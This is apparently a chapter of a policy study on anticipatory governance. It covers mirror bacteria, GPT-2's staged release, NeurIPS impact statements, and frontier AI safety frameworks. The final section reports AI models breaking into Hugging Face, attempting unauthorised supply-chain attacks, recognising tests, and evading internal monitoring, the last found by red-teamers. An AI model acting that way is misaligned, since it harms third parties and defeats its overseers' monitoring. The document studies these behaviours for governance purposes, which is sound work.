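Adamala and colleagues wanted a ban on research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and wanted funders to state publicly that they would not pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some of the materials. They did not ask for new limits on individual mirror molecules or on most research into synthetic cells. These measures would apply unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, so anyone who wanted to build it would have to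 produce that evidence first.

Adamala and colleagues think that mirror bacteria offer very little, since chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. If they are right, even a small chance of catastrophe would justify not building them, so the case for a ban does not require a precise probability of disaster, which nobody could supply. The uncertain probabilities mattered so much in the argument over grey goo because molecular assemblers promised large gains. A ban on AI is much harder to justify in this way because the expected benefits are very large.

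### How the concern began

Chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the danger in 1992, but mirror organisms seemed so far off that hardly anyone followed it up. In February 2019 the NSF gathered about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists for four days to think of exciting, high-risk research. They settled on mirror bacteria as a leading candidate, and the NSF later gave grants for early work towards making them. China and Germany also funded mirror biology.

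John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the workshop, told Ornes, "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool." He said no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been in the room. The chemists who made mirror molecules and the biologists who built synthetic cells did not know how far the other group had got, so neither could see how close their combined work might be to producing a living organism.

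The alarm about mirror life came instead from work on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been collecting information on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone on its biosecurity staff suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the foundation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity questions, including this one. Esvelt grew worried, and in February 2022 he explained his concerns over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong.

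Relman couldn't find one and began asking ecologists and immunologists. By late 2023 this had become an organised attempt to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, one of the immunologists, at first dismissed the danger because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier steps by which the body detects an invader. Kate Adamala, who had shared the first NSF grant, told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks herself. The group briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments before publishing its article and a 299-page technical report.

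### Responses and objections since 2024

Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the original meeting there. That spring, members of the *Science* group said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Further meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe.

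In March 2026 *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and called for international guardrails well before such organisms become possible. The US funding ban came four months later. According to 虎嗅网, no government has yet passed a law against the research. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published in November by the research organisation RAND, puts the first mirror organism ten to thirty years away.

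Some scientists think the warning is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told *Scientific American* in "Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn" that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also doubted the value of raising an alarm so early. Others point out that some sugars already exist in both forms, including on pathogens, and that the immune system can recognise both.

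These are good reasons to study how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules, but weaker reasons to permit a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues also support such studies, which do not require the organism. If Ellington is right that it would be feeble, the world loses an interesting experiment by not building it. His complaint about timing also faces Collingridge's dilemma, since a ban is easy to impose now mainly because no company or patient depends on mirror bacteria.

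Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has more at stake because his laboratory makes mirror molecules. He wants to develop mirror ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins in cells, because they could produce medicines more efficiently. Adamala would stop before mirror ribosomes, since she thinks it would be fairly easy to get from them to a living mirror cell. Zhu thinks a large gap would remain. This is the most important dispute in practice, because stopping before ribosomes would give up some medical benefits, but prohibiting only whole organisms might come too late to prevent mirror life.

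GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, quoted critics who suspected that the distant danger of mirror life was a convenient distraction from risky experiments on existing viruses. This resembles Nordmann's objection about scarce attention. But the US policy of July 2026 restricted both kinds of research, so in this case concern about one does not seem to have drawn attention away from the other.

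### RRI's part in the warning

There is little sign that RRI contributed to the warning. The *Science* article never mentions RRI and takes its inspiration from the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists. The people who first pursued the question worked on biosecurity at a foundation whose staff were employed to think about catastrophes. Ethicists attended the 2019 workshop, as RRI would recommend, but by Glass's account everybody there liked the idea. An immunologist might have been more useful. RRI usually treats inclusion as bringing in people with different values, but mirror life went unexamined for years partly because the people discussing it lacked a particular kind of knowledge.

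The group nevertheless did much of what RRI involves. It considered the possible results at least a decade ahead and invited experts to challenge its conclusions. Several members publicly gave up a goal they had worked towards, which makes the warning more credible because they had nothing obvious to gain from it. Adamala and Glass wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they did not call for a ban "often or lightly". Stopping was easier than in most fields because, as with the SPICE balloon, the research depended on grants and nobody had a product to sell.

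Britain's research councils held a public dialogue on synthetic biology in 2010, but the public had no part in the warning about mirror life. Scientists and biosecurity specialists developed it among themselves and with officials, much as their predecessors had done at Asilomar. Adamala and colleagues invited civil society and the public to join the discussion after publication, but by then they had already proposed which research to ban and which to leave unrestricted.

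Coefficient Giving also had unusual influence. It paid for Esvelt's early research and helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that members of the group set up to continue the discussion. The fund asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject and has supported many of the other meetings. People who disagree with the foundation's priorities have had fewer opportunities to shape the questions. This does not make the warning wrong, and government bodies have since reached similar conclusions.

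People from the RRI tradition joined the discussion in October 2025, when Arizona State University, the former home of the nanotechnology centre, and the University of Nevada, Reno held a workshop in Washington. The fund also helped to pay for this workshop, which drew more than 125 people, including biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and congressional staff. Gillum and colleagues describe it in the language of responsible innovation. They report support for "evidence gates", scientific milestones defined in advance that would trigger a review before work continued. The gates would apply to research that falls between single molecules and whole organisms, including research on mirror ribosomes, on which Zhu and Adamala disagree. Several participants also wanted structured public engagement, repeated as the science develops.

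The organisers polled the participants during the day. Eighty percent thought that governments should already be considering regulation, but 36 percent said they did not know how risky it would be to create mirror life. Only 27 percent supported prohibiting research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, while 31 percent were opposed and 42 percent were unsure. Gillum and colleagues still list as a point of consensus that such efforts should not proceed, which is hard to reconcile with the poll unless many participants changed their minds later that day.

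## First trials in AI research: the staged release of GPT-2 and conference impact statements

In February 2019 OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, had to decide whether to publish GPT-2, an AI model it had built and thought people might misuse. Its position was harder than that of the scientists who warned about mirror life, who could ask their colleagues not to create it because nobody had. A year later NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences, told authors to describe the effects their research might have on society. The staged release of GPT-2 and the NeurIPS requirement were early attempts to make AI researchers consider consequences as part of their work, and other procedures have since replaced both.

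### Why OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps

GPT-2 was a language model, which predicts the words likely to come next in a piece of text. It had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue a sentence or two with several realistic paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the release.

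AI researchers usually published their work openly, but nobody can recall a model once other people have downloaded it. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model and released a much smaller one, in what it called an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It had made four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Larger versions generally wrote better, and OpenAI released them from smallest to largest.

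| Date (2019) | Parameters | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple program for detecting them |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | A more accurate detector and an updated report |

The last release came on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

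According to Brundage, who worked on the plan, it was meant to let OpenAI learn about risks and benefits from the weaker versions and to avoid releasing the strongest version too early, which would have been irreversible. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) adds that OpenAI wanted to give society time to adapt. The plan is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions, although it only let OpenAI stop before the next release, not reverse an earlier one.

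Brundage points out that staged release suits systems that are expensive to build, because few others can quickly make the larger version. It would do much less to contain a new algorithm that anyone could run on an ordinary computer.

### What OpenAI learned between releases

OpenAI gave four outside research groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Their contracts required them to send OpenAI a progress report every four weeks and a copy of any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

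At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* story and picked the most readable results by hand. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's articles credible about 66 percent of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75 percent, about the same as genuine articles. In a second study, which selected the results automatically, the step up to the largest version made less difference than the step before it. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

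A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. The model learned each ideology fairly quickly and wrote consistently in that style. The training also made the model's output much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95 percent accuracy. But if the errors fell equally on human and machine writing, a website that checked a million posts by real people would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. Solaiman and colleagues therefore advised platforms to look at other signs too, such as how fast an account writes.

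OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring online forums where people had previously organised disinformation or harassment. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its own announcement had prompted much of it. Solaiman and colleagues report "minimal evidence of misuse", which is good evidence that amateurs did not take up GPT-2 in large numbers. Monitoring public forums reveals very little about governments and organised criminals, who do not plan operations there. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

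OpenAI also examined bias and found, for example, that GPT-2 usually portrayed a "criminal" as male. It considered misuse by terrorists but did not discuss misalignment, a reasonable omission for a model that could only continue text. But a list of concerns limited to misuse and bias would be a poor guide to the risks of a system that could act on its own.

### What nine months of delay achieved

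In February OpenAI announced that it had a finished model and was holding it back, which is the kind of public record that shows a process made a difference. A decision that the later research changed is much harder to find. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use could still alter its plan for the largest version, but neither did. Other organisations had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

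The process also lacked some of the features that made the SPICE stage gate work. EPSRC had five criteria and an outside panel, and it controlled the money. OpenAI made its own decision based on what it had learned, and did not say how credible the fake articles or how common the misuse would have to be for it to stop the release. Solaiman and colleagues say they found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and call for better ways to do so. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. This would make the evidence more trustworthy, but the developer would still decide how to act on it.

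The delay also depended on people outside OpenAI. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, reproduced GPT-2 and intended to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove it was possible. In most cases, OpenAI could not find out how far such efforts had got.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, but it had no control over how quickly the full version became widely available. Brundage reports that the website Talk to Transformer was running the full version less than an hour after its release, so anyone with an internet connection could use it.

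A staged release can also fail much earlier. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model itself. Someone leaked the model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

At best, staged release delays wide access to a capability. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) estimated that by July 2024 it cost about $20 to train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch. OpenAI kept GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, unpublished on its own computers and sold access to it, which let the company monitor customers and cut them off. Leading companies now make release decisions under safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie set levels of capability to required safeguards.

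### The link to responsible innovation

Miles Brundage co-wrote OpenAI's first announcement of GPT-2 and is the second author of its report. He was also finishing his doctorate under David Guston, which he had been working on when he spoke to Nick Beckstead in 2014. Erik Fisher, who led STIR, was on his committee.

His dissertation describes how the worry about GPT-2 developed. In February 2017 he and Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge, brought together about three dozen experts in fields such as machine learning, computer security and counterterrorism to discuss how people might misuse AI. The resulting 2018 report warned about machine-written text, among other things. A year later the same concern determined how OpenAI released GPT-2.

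That is a good example of anticipation as RRI understands it, because the group prepared for a type of problem without predicting a particular product. The experts foresaw fake media in general, but not pornographic videos with other people's faces inserted, which began to appear while Brundage and Avin were still writing.

Brundage gave these reasons, among others, for his poor verdict on AI governance along the four dimensions:

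- *Anticipation*: energy policy has official statistics, shared scenarios and an international climate panel that compares expert views, but AI forecasters mostly started from scratch. In a 2005 collection on the next 25 years of AI, the only reference to neural networks, the basis of nearly all later progress, was in passing.
- *Reflexivity*: AI researchers disagreed widely about how soon various advances would come, and wrongly assumed that their colleagues agreed with them.
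- *Inclusion*: NASA had asked a representative group of Americans to study and debate its options for dealing with asteroids. The White House's AI workshops of 2016, by contrast, were mainly lectures with questions afterwards.
- *Responsiveness*: statements of principle were too abstract to affect daily work. Researchers told Brundage that it was hard to recruit people for AI safety because improving capabilities was "sexier".

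This is one participant's judgement, based partly on his own interviews. He judges his own work by the same standards and concedes that his scenario workshop, whose 11 participants were mostly white and male, did very little for inclusion.

Brundage's main addition to RRI concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have a very wide range of uses. AI developers cannot foresee all the uses of a model, and copies cost almost nothing and spread within hours. Publication is therefore the last point at which the developer can prevent misuse, and Brundage argues that deciding what to publish, and when, has to be central to responsible innovation in AI. Earlier writers on RRI had often asked whether a technology such as nanotechnology would prove so general, but Brundage thinks there is already enough evidence that AI will.

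Developers therefore need to cooperate, because one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes something equivalent. Brundage, Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield argue that developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, all gain from cooperating, lose little if another developer doesn't cooperate, gain little by not cooperating themselves, and would all suffer if nobody cooperated. The release of GPT-2 partly met these conditions. The makers of GROVER, a similar model, also released it in stages, and Leahy withheld his model, but the Brown group had little to lose by publishing.

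The argument works well for misuse by outsiders but is less useful for misalignment, which could cause harm before publication.

### What NeurIPS asked of its authors

The NeurIPS requirement applied to far more people. For the 2020 conference, every paper had to include a statement of its "potential broader impact", covering ethical aspects and both good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences.

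The rules were unclear about what would happen if a statement was poor or alarming. The conference told authors on one page that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Technical reviewers could also refer a paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, examined what authors wrote. They put the 1,899 papers in random order and read the statements one by one, grouping similar passages into themes. After 300 they stopped, because further statements were adding little. They then counted how many of the 300 mentioned each theme. The main social themes were these:

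| Theme | Share of 300 statements | Example of a harm that authors mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Genetic risk scores that are more accurate for people of European ancestry |
| Privacy | 19.3% | Cheaper devices that make surveillance easier |
| Environment | 10% | Energy used to run the method |
| Labour | 6.3% | Automated calls that replace community health workers |
| Media | 6% | Manipulated images used for misinformation |

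These figures include statements that claimed a benefit, such as better protection of privacy, so the share of authors who named a harm is lower. Efficiency was the most common theme, at 30 percent, and authors generally treated it as an advantage.

No theme covered catastrophic risk, loss of control or misalignment. The nearest was robustness and reliability (21.3 percent), which included the safety of self-driving cars. Some authors may have raised larger dangers, but too few to form a theme. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), the other main study, covered all 1,898 statements and does not report such a theme either. It found the word "privacy" 403 times and "safety" 202 times, though a word count cannot show what kind of safety the authors meant. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use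 in detail.

The exercise probably contributed to this gap by asking each team to consider the effects of its own paper, since most papers make a small improvement to an existing method. One team wrote that its work was unlikely to help anyone misuse AI because it did not introduce "a radical new capability". Hundreds of teams could truthfully write the same even if their combined work produced such a capability.

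### How much thought went into the statements

The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10 percent of authors effectively opted out. In the most theoretical field the figure was 25 percent, so three quarters of the theorists wrote something even though they were allowed not to. Ashurst and colleagues found more words about positive effects than negative ones, though they call this a crude measure. They also cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers. The great majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and only 16 percent sought outside help.

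Timing was a more serious problem. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the wording that most authors had written their statements near the end of the research, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were well advanced. An author who discovered a serious danger at that stage could mention it, but had already done the work. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest that researchers start drafting much earlier, while they can still change the project.

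NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. From 2021, authors instead completed a checklist on good research practice, which included a question on whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page for this and other new requirements, but authors could use it for something else. Ashurst and colleagues thought one year, with little guidance, was too short a trial to judge the original idea.

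Other conferences adopted versions of the impact statement. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, "strongly encourages" authors to discuss the consequences of their work, according to *Atomist or Holist?* (2022). By 2025, some laws and company policies also required developers to anticipate harm, as Katzman, Dillahunt and Green report in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (2025). They object that developers often treat this as a one-time checklist and list dangers without acting on them. They want teams to decide beforehand who will take part and how they will respond to what they find, and to consider abandoning a system if they cannot reduce its risks enough.

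OpenAI's staged release met more of that standard than the NeurIPS statements did, because the company looked for problems while it could still withhold the model. NeurIPS could at most reject a paper, which would not have kept the research secret. Some authors had already posted their papers online, including the impact statements, before the conference published them. GPT-3 came under both kinds of scrutiny. Its paper had the longest impact statement of the year and won one of the conference's best paper awards, but only OpenAI could decide who could use the model.

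## Company safety frameworks: decision gates for dangerous capabilities

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it never said how much misuse would have made it stop. Safety frameworks are supposed to settle that kind of question in advance. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Eight of the twelve company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set conditions for halting development. (METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models.)

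The frameworks mainly address catastrophic risk and leave most diffuse social harm to other company policies. The EU's nanotechnology code had nearly the opposite focus and mentioned pathogenic viruses only in brackets.

### From a threshold to a decision

A company names an ability that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. Its staff test whether a model has reached that level. If it has, or they can't rule it out, the company applies the safeguards, and its leaders decide whether these are good enough to go ahead.

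The frameworks define their thresholds in words rather than scores. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it needs only a general goal to plan a new kind of cyberattack on "hardened targets" and carry it out from start to finish. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set its cyber threshold at the point where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's October 2024 policy set a weapons threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

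Both companies have since revised these documents. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1, which added a second type of threshold in some areas. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4, separates recommendations for the industry from the company's plans and provides for risk reports that outsiders review.

Words such as "many", "hardened" and "significantly" leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and said the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high". OpenAI had a model at that level less than a year and a half later.

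Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The development rule improves on the GPT-2 process, which dealt only with release.

An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and the company's top management decides. A board committee can delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has said that the committee formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's non-profit structure, welcomes this but points out that nobody outside the company knows when or why the committee acted. It also doubts that the committee is independent enough.

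### How this compares with the SPICE gate

| | SPICE stage gate | Company safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Safety, legal compliance, clear communication, future uses, public views | Thresholds for listed capabilities, and safeguards that reduce the risk enough |
| Who judges | An outside panel, which advised the funder | Company staff, who advise the company's leaders |
| Whether purposes are open to question | Partly: the panel asked about future uses, but the funder had already approved the project | No |
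| What outsiders can see | The panel examined the team's plans | Company summaries and some outside tests, with closer access for a few assessors since late 2026 |
| Who can stop the work | The funder, by withholding money | The company's leaders, and at OpenAI a board committee can delay a release |

The frameworks are much more specific about catastrophic harm than the SPICE criteria, under which the worst outcome came up only in a discussion of future uses. But a list of capabilities can miss new dangers, just as the US list of 15 pathogens could.

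The frameworks don't cover questions about purpose. OpenAI's staff can ask whether a model is too dangerous to release, but nobody in the process is responsible for asking whether the world needs a model that can break into well-protected networks, or who gains from one. OpenAI's stated reason for building such models, that defenders should find flaws before attackers do, may be a good one, but no panel examines it.

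Stilgoe's objection to size limits on geoengineering experiments therefore also applies here. ARIA never approves an experiment just because it is within the physical limit, but an AI company can release a model without the extra safeguards if the model falls below a threshold.

### The Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI first used its highest level in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

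OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. The most direct evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a web page was enough to let it run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

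Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, using two flaws that nobody had reported.

In the same post, OpenAI said that its safeguards were now good enough for release. In tests designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has further layers of protection, including software that looks for misuse, and at first it limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. But OpenAI does not say what refusal rate would have been too low, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

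The two announcements were 25 days apart. The rating clearly affected how OpenAI handled the model, since the company publicly recorded the new restrictions within a day of its decision. The larger pauses in training are harder to attribute to the rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

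OpenAI says it slowed down because of the possible Critical rating and because another of its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two-week pause in training followed the break-in, which was probably a bigger reason for it than the Critical threshold. OpenAI estimates that monitoring, one of the new precautions, adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

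In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. OpenAI did not break its rules by releasing a Critical model, because its framework allows release with sufficient safeguards. But people who had thought the rating barred release learned that it only required more protection.

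### What the UK's tests confirmed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, later tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

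| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI thinks the results support the Critical rating for both models. The test was easier than a real attack because no defenders were responding and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also found limits to what the first of the two models could do. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware was 39 percent, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the top difficulty level. Whether that counts as breaking into "many" hardened systems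 is a matter of judgement.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Its results therefore support OpenAI's judgement of the models' capabilities but do not show that the safeguards were good enough, which was the question that decided the release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but the results had less influence because they became public about two weeks after the launch.

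The safeguards also have to deal with misalignment, and the outside evidence on this is less favourable. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it never attacked the surrounding systems in tests that tempted it to, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 56 percent of them. But on 28 September AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests set up different situations, so both results can be right, but a company that relied only on its own tests would have missed AISI's finding.

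### Assessors inside the companies

Testing a model just before release is too late for some of the worst risks, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues. A company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it, and much depends on how well the company monitors it. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted outside assessors to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo had an interest in this proposal because it hoped to be one of those assessors, but the argument fits RRI's advice to start early.

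Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have roughly the same access as employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a defined task:

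- *Apollo Research* is sending six people for four months to examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- *METR* is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- *Transluce*, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- *Goodfire* studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

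The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

The agreements restrict what these organisations may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's full report goes to the same board committee that can delay releases. Both organisations may tell readers how the restrictions affected their work, which at least makes the gaps visible. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded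 Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

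Even limited access can reveal serious problems. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes three weeks of testing by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, which also did not cover all reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models, partly because of the testing and partly because of the Hugging Face break-in.

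Under their terms, none of the assessors can stop a training run or a release. The SPICE panel could not stop the balloon test on its own either, but it advised a funder that had no product to sell.

### When the US government stepped in

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. Later, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

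An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had said that it did not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Collingridge expected late control to be slow and costly, but the government had Anthropic's models withdrawn quickly even though they were already in use. This was possible because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and can cut off access. Nobody could have withdrawn GPT-2 once people had downloaded it. The order also came from a body that earned nothing from the models, which is rare among the cases so far.

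In other ways the intervention was a poor example of a decision gate. The SPICE team knew the five criteria and could work towards them, but in early November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not release details of the new arrangement. Without published criteria, companies can't prepare properly and the public can't judge whether a decision was made for safety or other reasons. Taking a product off the market also doesn't necessarily stop the company from using the model internally.

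### Rules that change under competition

Companies can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. The current version has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

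Anthropic (2026) explained that more than two years of experience had shown the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The risk reports and outside reviews are evidence of that aim. Anthropic also publishes old versions of the policy with the changes marked, so outsiders can see what it has weakened. But a promise to pause mattered most when pausing would let a competitor get ahead, and the new policy gives less assurance that Anthropic would pause in that case.

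OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to admit the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

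The exception is reasonable if one company's restraint achieves nothing once another has released an equally dangerous model. That may be true of misuse, because criminals will use the less protected system. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because a second uncontrolled model adds its own danger whatever the first one does. The exception's effect also depends on which of Brundage's two games the companies are playing. If each company would prefer to be careful as long as the others are, a public admission could help by showing everyone when cooperation has failed. If each would rather race ahead regardless, the exception gives them all an excuse to do so.

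*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April 2026 revision of the company's framework as an improvement overall, but says the new governance section is thin, relies too much on internal judgement and provides little accountability to outsiders.

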